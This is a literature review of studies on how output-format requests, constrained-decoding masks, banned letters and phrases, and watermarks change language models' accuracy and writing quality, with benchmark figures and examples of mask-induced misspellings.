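In *Navigating the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues at American Express (2025) found that the output format had no causal effect on GPT-4o's answers in 43 of 48 scenarios. The scenarios are 24 task-format pairings, each judged at two significance thresholds. To make the prompts comparable, the researchers converted one template into each format. The main tests requested the format in the prompt and used no mask, so they measure only the effect of the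 request.

A comparison can be unfair even with identical prompts if one condition gives the model more room to answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) uses three conditions to separate the effect of the mask from the effect of extra room. The model writes freely for up to 256 tokens, writes freely but stops after the first line, or writes a first line under a mask. The last two differ only in the mask, so comparing them excludes any benefit from extra room to explain.

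### Formatting too early

Another explanation is that the model has to start formatting before it has finished reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) calls this premature serialization. In the most extreme version, the model gives its answer first, so any reasoning that follows comes too late to affect the answer. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did this in every JSON-mode response on the last-letter task. The mask did not force this order, because JSON mode requires valid JSON but no particular order of fields.

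A schema can also leave no room for reasoning. On hard competition mathematics, Fan found that GPT-4o scored 17% with an answer-only schema and 59% when the schema included one field for reasoning, slightly above its 56% in free text. Both schemas used braces and quotation marks, so the missing reasoning explains the lower score better than the punctuation does.

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and format the result afterwards. An earlier paper, *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), warned that structured generation can restrict reasoning and proposed turning on the mask only after the model writes a trigger token. Ray's version is "reason free, constrain late". Reddy and colleagues recommend much the same procedure but explain its success differently. They say that a draft in the context makes the required braces and field names more likely,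 so Z rises and the mask distorts less.

Drafting first should help under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which one is right. Running the same prompt with the mask on and off is a better test.

### Too little spare capacity

Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity. To write valid JSON, a model has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and field order while it solves the problem. A model with capacity to spare can do both, but one near its limit starts to drop reasoning steps. The harm to reasoning should therefore be greatest for small models on hard tasks, and it should grow as the schema gets more complicated.

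The errors fit this account fairly well. Fan examined problems that models solved in free text but got wrong with an elaborate JSON schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out reasoning in 20 of its 35 failures. In 12 of its 21 failures, GPT-4o kept the right method but made an arithmetic mistake.

"Capacity" covers more than one problem, though. Haiku lost 36 points with the elaborate schema, but nearly half of its responses hit the 2,048-token limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 reduced the loss to about 5 points, so most of the original loss came from running out of tokens. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points without reaching the limit, and raising it barely helped.

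How much capacity a model has to spare is also hard to tell in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku were about equally accurate in free text, yet Sonnet lost almost no accuracy with the same schema. Fan points to efficiency, since on problems that both models solved, Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. This is some independent support for the idea of spare capacity, but a short solution may also leave fewer steps for the format to disrupt. Fan requested formats through prompts, JSON mode and tool calls, and did not test masks that enforce a full schema. The experiments therefore show that a format can reduce accuracy without such a mask, but not whether the mask would reduce it further.

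## Whether the mask or the requested format lowers accuracy

Separating the effect of the requested format from that of the mask requires testing the same model on the same questions under three conditions. The model answers in free text, then in a format requested only in the prompt, then in that format with a mask added. The drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second is the effect of the request, and any further drop in the third is the effect of the mask. Lee and colleagues call the total loss the format tax.

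### The comparison that began the dispute

Tam and colleagues compared four conditions, from strictest to loosest: JSON mode, which applied a mask; format instructions, which only asked for JSON, XML or YAML; a two-step version, which converted a free-text answer afterwards; and no format at all. On the three reasoning tasks, looser conditions usually scored higher. But the conditions also differed in the order of the fields and, as Kurt objected, in the quality of the prompts.

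A later test in the same paper fits poorly with the idea that stricter constraints lower accuracy more. It used a mask OpenAI had just released that enforces a full schema, which is stricter than JSON mode. With this mask, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 87.2% when only the prompt asked for the format. It also scored higher with the mask on joining last letters (86.1% compared with 84.7%) and about the same on tracking shuffled objects. Free text still scored highest on two of the three tasks. Scores varied by several points between prompt wordings, so these results don't prove that the mask helped, but they show no sign that it lowered accuracy compared with asking for the format in the prompt.

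The requested format could greatly affect accuracy. On GSM8K, without a mask, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text, 74.7% when told simply to reply in JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields. Almost all its JSON parsed, so broken syntax can't explain the drop. Broken syntax might explain the drop for Claude 3 Haiku, which fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the fields, because 60% of its JSON answers on this test failed to parse.

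The losses were also limited to reasoning tasks. On classification tasks, accuracy was about as high with JSON mode as without it, and sometimes higher. The clearest gain came when Gemini 1.5 Flash picked one of 49 diagnoses for a patient. Tam and colleagues suggest that the mask helped by narrowing the choice of answers, but JSON mode by itself guarantees only valid JSON, not a diagnosis from the list.

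### The same prompt with the mask on and off

Lee and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment in April 2026. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Three of the four tasks had correct answers: 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The fourth consisted of 500 writing assignments. Each output could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

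For each reasoning task and format, the researchers wrote prompts that contained the grammar, two worked examples, or both, and ran every prompt with and without the mask. On the open-weight models, the prompt with both the grammar and the examples lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect appeared even without the mask. The mask contributed to the effect in 15 and was the sole cause in only 3.

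The mask's effect looks smaller in the 36-to-3 count of significant cells than in the averages, where it accounts for 1.6 of the 5.5 points lost, or nearly 30%. A drop of a point or two rarely reaches significance with 198 or 500 questions, so the count misses most small mask effects. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, the average loss across all tasks and formats was 3.5 points without the mask and 6.7 with it, so the mask lowered accuracy nearly as much as the request did.

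Lee and colleagues excluded the condition in which a mask is applied but the prompt doesn't mention the format, because it produced incoherent output. The 1.6 points are therefore the accuracy lost to a mask when the prompt already requests the format. The request itself lowers accuracy, but it also makes the required tokens more likely, which raises the allowed mass Z, so the mask changes the model's output distribution less. Estimates of the two losses should therefore not treat them as independent.

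### Mathematics in JSON and XML

The mask lowered accuracy considerably in one group of results, although the average doesn't show this. When Qwen3-32B answered competition mathematics problems in JSON, its accuracy fell by 6.8 points without the mask and by 12.7 points with it. Three of the other five open models showed the same pattern.

| Model | Free text (%) | Change with JSON requested | Change with JSON requested and masked |
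|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Averaged over the six models, requesting the format lowered accuracy by 6.6 points here, and adding the mask lowered it by another 4.3. With XML, the mask lowered accuracy by a further 4 to 8 points in five of the six models.

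The rules of the grammars may explain this. The schema had a field for reasoning, so the mask covered the working as well as the answer. A JSON string allows a backslash only before a few characters, so a model that writes a square root in LaTeX notation, `\sqrt`, breaks the rule unless it doubles the backslash. It also can't start a new line in the ordinary way. The XML grammar banned < and > from the reasoning because XML uses them for tags, so a model could not write an inequality as it normally would. A mask meant to control presentation therefore also constrained the reasoning. This is an inference from the rules, not a measured cause, but other figures fit it. For Qwen3-32B in JSON, the mask added only 0.3 points to the loss on science questions and 0.5 on logic puzzles. In LaTeX, where mathematical notation is legal, it added nothing to that model's loss on mathematics.

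GPT-5.4-nano had the worst single result. It solved 88.9% of the mathematics problems in free text and lost 2.7 points when asked for XML. With the XML mask on, it lost 59.4 points. Its answers shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and some contained a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the solution should have been. It lost 28.7 points with the LaTeX mask and none with the JSON mask. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained the newer model for structured output only in JSON, and that the training didn't carry over to other grammars.

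### What the grader accepts

The grading mostly explains why these losses seem to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' proof that a mask can't make a permitted correct answer less likely. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer even if the output broke the format, so a right answer in broken XML scored a point, but the mask prevented such outputs. Under such a grader, apart from chance, a mask can lower the score only by blocking outputs that the grader would have accepted.

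GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 86.2% with the XML request alone to 29.5% with the mask added. If nothing else changed, at least 56.7% of its unmasked outputs were correct but outside the grammar. Perhaps the model wrote out its reasoning before the first tag, where the grammar allowed no text.

Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer wrapped in a code fence as wrong, so the mask could raise accuracy just by preventing the fence. The effect can be large. When Gemma 2 9B was asked for JSON on GSM8K, it scored 0% without the mask, because only 0.2% of its outputs parsed, and 86.7% with it. Without a mask, the model still scored 82.9% when it could reason in free text and add a short JSON answer at the end, so it could already do the arithmetic.

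Their results are more telling when the mask covered only the final JSON, because nearly all outputs already parsed and repairs could not inflate the gain. Llama 3 8B correctly joined the last letters of four names 53.6% of the time, both without a mask and with one that enforced only the format. A validity constraint requiring four letters raised the score to 71.0%. This 17.4-point gain is the largest they report from this kind of constraint. With eight names, the same model's score rose from 15.5% to 28.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the ten models that solved problems, had less room to improve and rose from 93.9% to 95.7% on the four-name task. An eleventh model, Qwen3-32B, only extracted answers from other models' reasoning.

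The study reports output lengths for six models, with averages between 73 and 304 tokens. The validity gains came mainly from correctly copying the result of finished reasoning into the answer. On the hardest task, problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, the researchers tested only the forced "step by step" opening, on models that already had a mask on the answer, and never compared mask with no mask. Three models gained between 1 and 2.5 points. Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6 points, which is about two of the thirty problems set each year, and its scores varied by nearly as much between runs.

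Both studies nevertheless show that the request affects accuracy. With the mask on in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on the last-letters task when it reasoned inside the JSON object and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Kurt tested the same model on the same task, also in masked JSON but with a different prompt, and it scored 77%. Changing the prompt therefore raised this model's score by 75 points, while the mask never added more than 17.4 points on this task. The mask helped other models far more. Under Nguyen and colleagues' strict grading, enforcing the JSON format alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 23.1% to 86.7%.

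### Wrong answers in the right format

Ray graded each output twice, once leniently, counting any correct answer, and once strictly, also requiring valid JSON. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 short synthetic problems. Under lenient grading, the mask lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. Under strict grading, accuracy was 12.0% without the mask and 11.0% with it. On two-step arithmetic, the mask lowered accuracy from 32.2% to 5.3% under lenient grading but raised it from 3.3% to 5.3% under strict grading.

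The schema in that test had a field only for the answer. Without the mask, two thirds of the arithmetic outputs broke the format, and some may have included working that the schema would have excluded. In a smaller study of four models, Ray found that a masked schema with a field for a short rationale scored 36.5%, compared with 26.8% for a masked schema with only an answer field and 31.5% for JSON requested in the prompt. The figures are rough, with only 400 problems per condition, but they suggest that leaving no space for reasoning lowered accuracy more than the mask did.

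A rise in well-formed wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons worse. On Ray's true-or-false puzzles, the mask raised strict accuracy from 27.2% to 33.3%. It also raised the share of well-formed wrong answers by 60.5 points, even though the reasoning was no worse, because the model had been getting most of these puzzles wrong in broken JSON and now got them wrong in valid JSON.

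Lenient grading cannot explain two of Ray's results. Qwen2.5-3B lost 15.3 points even when only valid JSON counted. In the calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid entries with or without the mask, but its accuracy fell by 43.5 points with it. In 102 of the 104 failures under the mask, the only mistake was the length of the meeting. A general loss of reasoning ability would probably have caused more varied mistakes. The mask may have forced an unfamiliar field order, since the request mentions the duration first and the schema lists it fourth, after the start time. The software may also have affected the results. When Ray ran the same masked task on two popular serving programs, the Qwen models scored similarly on both, but SmolLM2-1.7B did not. SmolLM2-1.7B is also an exception to Ray's general finding, because its unmasked JSON was so poor that the mask improved its accuracy.

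Masks for program code can also lower accuracy if they wrongly reject valid programs. *Language Models Need Some Space* attributes this loss to a mismatch between the language the model learned and the narrower version the mask allows.

### How a request changes the content

Requesting a format often makes the answer shorter. In roughly 110,000 paired answers from Lee and colleagues' open-weight models, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than their free-text counterparts, and the median difference was 162 tokens. When a model answered a question correctly in free text, it got the same question wrong in a format about a quarter of the time (24.1% without the mask, 25.9% with it). These reversals were least common when the two answers had similar lengths, and their rate exceeded 40% when the format had shortened or lengthened the answer most. The models sampled at random and answered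 each question once, so some reversals would have occurred without any format. The dependence on length is harder to attribute to chance, and it was almost identical with the mask on and off.

A format request usually comes with more instructions, which may themselves lower accuracy. Fan tested this with a prompt that required the same content as the elaborate JSON schema (the known values, the approach, a check of each step) but in ordinary prose. On 100 hard competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with a one-line prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with the JSON version. The extra instructions therefore lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 19.4.

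In a single comparison on those problems, the strictness of the mask was a poor predictor of the same model's accuracy. The model scored 60% in free text and 51% in JSON mode, which masks invalid JSON but imposes no schema. With the long JSON instructions and no mask, it scored 34%. It scored 10% when forced to reply through a function call, a structured request to another program, because it submitted its arguments without first writing out any reasoning.

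A format request can change a model's answers even when a question has no right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for one-word choices, such as the name of a tree, first in prose and then in a data format. The models already gave similar answers in prose, where 94% of the trees were oaks. The format request lowered average surprisal, a measure of how unusual the answers are, from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six models showed a clear shift individually, all towards the common answer, and the most original model shifted furthest. A one-word answer leaves no room for reasoning to go wrong, so the format request must be able to change the choice of content more directly.

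The evidence on prose comes from the writing assignments in *The Format Tax*. Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, with no mask, and had GPT-5.2 judge the results on a percentage scale. Scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points. To check whether the judge simply disliked the markup, the researchers removed it and had the prose judged again. The losses barely changed, which means the writing itself was worse. A separate reasoning stage nearly removed the loss on questions with right answers, but it did not help with writing, where the models lost 6.5 to 18.6 points. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the coherence of longer text, but it tests only the effect of requesting a format, and the study has no matching figures for writing under a mask.

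### Which models lose accuracy

Most of the large losses occurred in small or older models. Three of the four commercial models in Lee and colleagues' study (Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format, and they often did better on logic puzzles. Haiku and Grok also lost no accuracy under a JSON mask, the only kind of mask their providers offered. GPT-5-nano, the oldest of the four, lost 5.2 points without the mask and 8.0 with it.

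Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's results, which seems to contradict this, but most of the loss came from a token limit a quarter the size of Lee and colleagues'. Fan's schema was also far more elaborate. With a schema that had a single reasoning field, Haiku did slightly better than in free text.

Yuan and colleagues found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, but their test conditions would also have made a loss hard to detect. GPT-4o scored about 95% on GSM8K in every format. On the study's questions about running computer systems, accuracy rose from 25% in free text to 33% in JSON, but they counted this as no effect because the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). The few significant effects went in both directions. JSON lowered the score on the shuffled-objects task from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML raised the score on the last-letters task from 94.0% to 97.7%. The results rule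 out a large, general loss for GPT-4o on tasks of this difficulty, but not a loss of a few points. In further tests, Yuan and colleagues found that format changes affected the reasoning model o3 less than GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

Training may matter as much as size. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared base models, which are trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Across 11 models, masks often helped the base models, while the instruction-tuned ones frequently got worse at generation tasks but stayed stable on classification. They argue that a mask forces a tuned model out of its usual natural-language patterns and into structured wording to which it assigns lower probability. The pattern fits the incoherent output that Lee and colleagues saw when they masked a model without telling it the format,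 although low probability alone is not evidence of distortion. Schall and de Melo likewise found that masks work well only with adapted prompts and enough examples. Lee and colleagues gave at most two examples, and most of the loss remained.

If training on structured output removes the loss, the strongest models should show little of it. In Fan's test on 133 AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% with an elaborate JSON request. On graduate-level science questions, it lost 4.0 points. Neither difference is statistically significant alone. Pooling them gives p = 0.024, but Fan decided to pool them after seeing the results. With extended thinking on, the AIME loss shrank to 2.3 points, which is also not statistically significant.

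The evidence that some models are immune to format effects also has a weakness. Fan's main example of a model unharmed by an elaborate schema is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 93% with the most elaborate schema in the original test. Two later reruns of that condition gave 60% and 63%, while Sonnet's scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the software that serves the model. That may be right, but a real loss from the format would also look like a drop confined to the most elaborate schema.

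Fan expects the largest losses on problems that a model solves 50% to 70% of the time, but found no public mathematics benchmark in that range for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 solved 28.8% of 500 much harder problems in free text, and using JSON changed that score by 0.2 points.

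## What bans on words and letters do to prose

A ban on a letter or a long list of words blocks tokens that ordinary prose needs in almost every sentence, so the allowed mass Z falls lower and more often than it does under a format mask, which mostly governs punctuation and layout. Masks harm writing most clearly when they enforce these bans. Much of the harm comes from the mask rather than the missing words, since the same models could often obey the same bans in readable prose when the software enforced them differently.

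### Writing without a vowel

Melcer and colleagues tested lipograms with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model. They gave it five tasks: write a story, describe elephants, explain how to tie a tie, critique the Mona Lisa and summarise the history of artificial intelligence. Each task had five versions, one for each banned vowel. The model answered all 25 prompts with and without a mask, using up to 200 tokens per answer.

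Four AI researchers rated each text without knowing which method had produced it. They scored its quality from 1 to 5, regardless of whether it obeyed the ban, and how well it followed the ban's intent from 1 to 3. Any text that contained the forbidden letter automatically got 1 for intent.

Without the mask, every text contained the forbidden letter, and quality averaged 4.68. The mask eliminated the letter, but average quality fell to 3.56, and intent averaged 2.32. These scores are rough because each text had only one rating, but the gap in quality is about three times its standard error.

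Raters must have given the masked text many very high and very low marks, because the standard deviation is 1.69 and the largest possible on this scale for an average of 3.56 is 1.92. This fits the published samples, in which a masked description of elephants without the letter O reads almost normally, but a masked story without E is barely legible by its end.

The model wrote better lipograms on the same prompts when the sampler could go back several words after a violation, scoring 4.52 for quality and 2.84 for intent.

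### How a mask produces "unches"

Many of the masked texts avoid what is banned through misspellings, dropped letters, look-alike characters or a switch of language rather than through apt wording. In the instructions for tying a tie, which had to avoid the letter I, the reader must fold one end over by "about four to four and a half unches".

Melcer and colleagues don't list the tokens, but the rule suggests how this happened:

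1. After "four and a half", the model gives nearly all its probability to "inches".
2. The mask forbids that token, along with "in", "i" and every other fragment that contains the letter.
3. Only a thin tail of unlikely tokens remains. The mask rescales it to sum to one, so a fragment such as "un" can go from negligible to likely.
4. With "un" in the text, the model still expects a unit of length, and the most plausible way to finish the word is "ches".

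As in the sentence about the 30-year mortgage, the mask acts too late. It blocks the forbidden token only when that token would come next, and by then no other word fits the sentence.

Masking produces other workarounds in the same way. In a history of artificial intelligence generated with tokens containing "a" masked, scientists study "the workings of the brn". The token "brain" contains the forbidden letter, but "br" and "n" do not. The same text includes Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. These pass because the software compares character codes, and the Cyrillic "а" has a different code from the Latin "a". Accented letters pass too, which produced "Moná Licá" and "Fránce".

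The history written without the letter U calls artificial intelligence a field of "компьютерная наука", Russian for "computer science". In all these cases the model kept the word it was going to write and changed only the spelling or the language. The prompt had stated the ban, but models read tokens, not letters. Melcer and colleagues note that language models often fail at tasks that depend on individual letters.

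### Misspelling that spreads

The masked story without E is about a cobbler. The model writes "His daily task" near the start and "skillful hand" a little later. By the last lines it writes "Hs thmb, hnd", dropping the I, U and A even though the mask allowed them.

Most likely, the model's earlier misspellings led it to predict more text of the same kind. Sinha and colleagues found the same tendency with wrong sums, and this story suggests that it extends to damaged prose. But the story is a single sample from a small model, and misspellings don't always spread. In the masked tie instructions without O, the model writes "anchered" in the first step but uses ordinary English for the rest of the text.

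Masks also force unusual token splits, even in correctly spelled words, and these splits alone might disrupt a model's output. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested this by splitting prompts into single characters. Models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text, could not continue these prompts fluently. Models became able to do so when they were later trained to follow instructions. Mistral-7B-Instruct has had this later training, so the misspellings probably did more damage to the cobbler's story than the unusual splits did.

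Older models broke down in more varied ways. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (Roush, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a writing tool that masks any token that breaks a chosen rule, such as a ban on a letter or a required number of syllables. Under heavy filters, models produced gibberish, repetition, profanity and computer code. These failures became more likely as the filter removed more tokens and more probable ones, that is, as Z fell.

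In the same paper, Roush and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 predicted novels that human authors had written without the letter E. Masking the letter improved the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, from 237 to 212. Perplexity on these novels couldn't have got worse, because a mask never lowers the probability of a text it permits. The improvement is in predicting human writing, so it isn't evidence about the quality of what the model itself writes without the letter.

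### Eight thousand banned phrases

Many people want to remove the clichés from machine-written fiction, a more common need than avoiding the letter E. Paech and colleagues compiled lists of these clichés by comparing 2,000 stories from each model they studied with human writing. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do.

Paech and colleagues then had this model write stories for 1,000 prompts while banning 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 words and phrases. GPT-5 graded the stories for spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. Without any ban, they scored 67.8 out of 100. With 8,000 words and phrases banned by token, using a logit bias of −100, the score fell to 28. The stories became repetitive, ungrammatical and incoherent, and the researchers consider the method unusable even with 2,000 banned.

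Their own sampler kept every listed pattern out of the stories, and the score rose slightly above the baseline. The absence of these clichés therefore can't explain the collapse under token banning.

The collapse happens because the token ban also blocks harmless text. A ban on "catatonic" can block every word that starts with "cat", and a ban on a phrase that starts with "voice" can block the word "voice" itself. Even if each of the 8,000 patterns removed a different token, the model would lose only about 3% of Gemma 3's vocabulary, but many harmless words and sentences begin with those tokens.

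The sampler backtracks only after a complete banned pattern has appeared, so "cat" and "voice" remain available outside those patterns. Because it matches text rather than tokens, it can also remove sentence patterns that have no characteristic token, such as "It's not X, it's Y", which it eliminated from the output of a small Qwen model.

When it goes back and draws again, the sampler considers only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top candidate's, a rule called min-p. Paech and colleagues illustrate it with a request for an essay on tapestry weaving, when "tapestry" is on the list:

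- "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the runner-up, "Mural", has 0.0005.
- At a ban strength of 0.2, the sampler divides the first figure by 100, which gives 0.0099.
- "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, and the cut-off is a tenth, so "Tapestry" stays.

A mask at that point would have forced the model to write "Mural" or something worse. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of the listed patterns in ordinary stories but allowed them all when the prompt asked for a phrase by name. Going back and rewriting cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

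No human graded these stories, and Paech and colleagues call for a study with human raters. A bias against clichés in the judging might explain the small gain over the baseline, but it could hardly explain a fall of 40 points.

### Finding another way to say it

A story's plot isn't fixed, so a model may avoid a banned word by changing what happens. Translation and rewriting are stricter tests because the meaning is fixed in advance.

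In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) trained a small English-to-Czech translation model. The model translated 50 sentences, then translated each one again with the content words of its first translation banned or penalised. They scored the second translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. They used up to 1,000 human translations of each sentence, so a good paraphrase had a fair chance of credit.

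| Rule on the first translation's content words | Banned words that still appeared | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 46.5 |
| Soft penalty of 0.5 | 73% | 46.0 |
| Soft penalty of 1 | 62% | 42.6 |
| Soft penalty of 3 | 30% | 26.8 |
| Complete ban | 9% | 8.7 |

A light penalty removed words that had good substitutes, with almost no loss of translation quality. A complete ban also removed words without good substitutes, and quality collapsed. It fell further when the software banned every fragment of the forbidden words instead of the whole words. On COMET, another automatic measure, translations scored 0.60 without constraints, 0.06 with a complete ban on whole words, and −0.34 with a complete ban on fragments.

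Even under the complete ban, 9% of the forbidden words still appeared. The software compares exact tokens and the count ignores capitalisation, so a capital letter or a different split into tokens was probably enough to bypass the ban. The model also used other forms of banned words, which is easy in Czech because nouns and verbs have many endings. Jon and colleagues reduced this by training the model on word stems, but it still happened in many cases.

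The choice of banned words matters as much as the strictness of the ban. In a second test, the software penalised only words that did not occur in the reference translation. A strong penalty raised BLEU from 46.5 to 49.4, or to 53.4 when the model had been trained to read the list of forbidden words as part of its input. COMET fell slightly in both cases, and a real user would have no reference translation to build the list from. Even so, the BLEU gains suggest that removing poor word choices can improve a text.

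In the most ambitious rewriting test, *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) turned all of *The Great Gatsby*, about 47,000 words, into a lipogram. They masked every token containing an E. They also trained the models on pairs of paraphrases, explored 20 partial sentences at a time, chose the version of each paragraph closest in meaning to the original, and corrected the result with a grammar checker.

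Llama 3 8B made the fewest grammar mistakes, about 1.1 per paragraph, compared with 1.2 in Fitzgerald's text. The same checker both corrected and graded the text, which biases the result in the model's favor, but mistakes stayed low even when the researchers skipped the correction. The training on paraphrases mattered most. On the first 200 paragraphs, leaving it out while keeping the mask unchanged raised the number of mistakes from 0.9 to 26.5 per paragraph. Leaving out the wide search and the choice among versions made almost no difference.

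The meaning survived less well than the grammar. The rewritten paragraphs had an average similarity to the originals of 0.71, where 1 means identical, but just deleting every E from the novel scored 0.61. Early in the book, the narrator introduces his father's advice with "he told me". Both pronouns contain an E, and Llama 3 wrote "I told him" instead, so the son now advises the father. Later, Fitzgerald's narrator comes back from the East, but Llama 3's comes back to India. Such errors are harder to notice than "unches" because every word is real and the sentences are grammatical.

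Balasubramanian and colleagues also varied the severity of the ban by excluding other letters from the first 200 paragraphs. Excluding any of the 16 rarest letters, up to U at 3.6% of English text, caused little loss. Beyond that, similarity fell steadily as the excluded letters' share of text grew, and grammar mistakes rose sharply. When all five vowels were banned, the model wrote rows of brackets.

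A letter's frequency only roughly predicts the harm from banning it, though. Mistral lapsed into Russian under a ban on U, which is a mild constraint for most subjects but a severe one for a history of computing.

### Why predictable text suffers most

Watermarks restrict word choice much less than bans do. In the word-list design, the favoured list changes at every step and usually holds half of the vocabulary. *MorphMark* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on three OPT models with 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters. Perplexity, here a rough measure of how unnatural the text is, rose by 10% to 13%.

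The average covers steps that differ greatly. If ten words would fit equally well, about five of them are on the favoured list, and the sampler can pick one of those without making the text worse. If one word has 99% of the probability, it is left off the favoured list half the time. A strict watermark, which forbids every word off the list, then leaves a Z of at most 0.01 and forces a word that the model had given almost no probability. In the same case, a watermark that only adds 2 to the scores of favoured words raises the chance of a wrong word from 1% to about 4%.

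Wang and colleagues prove that strengthening a watermark helps less when the favoured words have less probability to begin with, and that beyond some point the loss of quality outweighs the gain in detectability. Their method therefore weakens the watermark at steps where those words are improbable.

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) describes a stress test that blocks a model's top candidates at the start of each word and lets it finish the word freely. In prose the model can use synonyms and roundabout phrasing, but computer code consists largely of terms that have no substitute, such as the keyword "return". Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite short Python functions while adding a watermark. As they strengthened the watermark, word-list methods broke working functions faster than most of the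 alternatives.

Prose also has predictable stretches, such as names, dates, quotations and units of measurement (for example, "inches" after "four and a half").

The watermarks now in wide use avoid the problem because they don't forbid any tokens. Google's SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution and uses a secret key to choose among them. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On 500 open-ended questions, the watermark affected the prose no more than a change of random seed did. On programming problems, Llama's correctness fell by 3.1 points, while Gemma's did not measurably change.

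According to Nemecek and colleagues, Google has used this watermark in Gemini since 2024, and every Claude model released after 2 August 2026 carries one based on it. Outsiders can't check the settings either company uses.

By the same reasoning, a filter for toxic words should rarely act, because most prose doesn't need slurs and Z would stay close to 1. The filter should mainly damage texts that need the words, such as a court report that quotes abuse, and harmless words that contain a forbidden string. None of these studies tests such a filter, and Paech and colleagues leave it to future work.

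### Whether the damage grows with length

None of these studies plots prose quality against length under a fixed ban. The masked lipograms stop at 200 tokens, and the published settings for Paech and colleagues' stories limit each to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

Their paper does include a test on stories of about 30,000 tokens, written over many turns and graded by Claude Sonnet 4. It covers only the original model and versions trained to avoid the listed phrases, not token banning or the backtracking sampler. The researchers compared two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, teaches a model to prefer one continuation over another. Their own method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), adjusts the scores of a phrase's first token and its possible replacements, and keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

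| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary stories | 30,000-token stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 54.6 | 26.9 |
| Token ban, 8,000 patterns | 28 | not tested |

Using DPO to suppress 8,000 patterns lowered the model's score by about a fifth on ordinary stories and nearly half on long ones. Paech and colleagues attribute this to repetition and other faults that get worse over many turns. The two tests used different judges and scales, so the fractions aren't strictly comparable. FTPO suppressed a similar share of the phrases without lowering the score at either length. Avoiding thousands of phrases therefore doesn't in itself make long stories worse, but a model with damaged word choice may do relatively worse the longer it writes. If token banning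 behaves like DPO in this respect, its score of 28 would be even lower at 30,000 tokens.

Two other tests used texts of intermediate length. In one, Fernandez and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B rewrite excerpts from Dickens and watermarked the output. When the model rewrote an excerpt in one pass, similarity to the original was 0.94 for 500 tokens and 0.84 for 4,000, and the longest rewrites were only 70% as long as the originals. When it rewrote the longer excerpts 500 tokens at a time, similarity stayed at 0.91. But the test used only five excerpts per length and had no version without a watermark. A model this small may well start to summarise a long passage even without a watermark.

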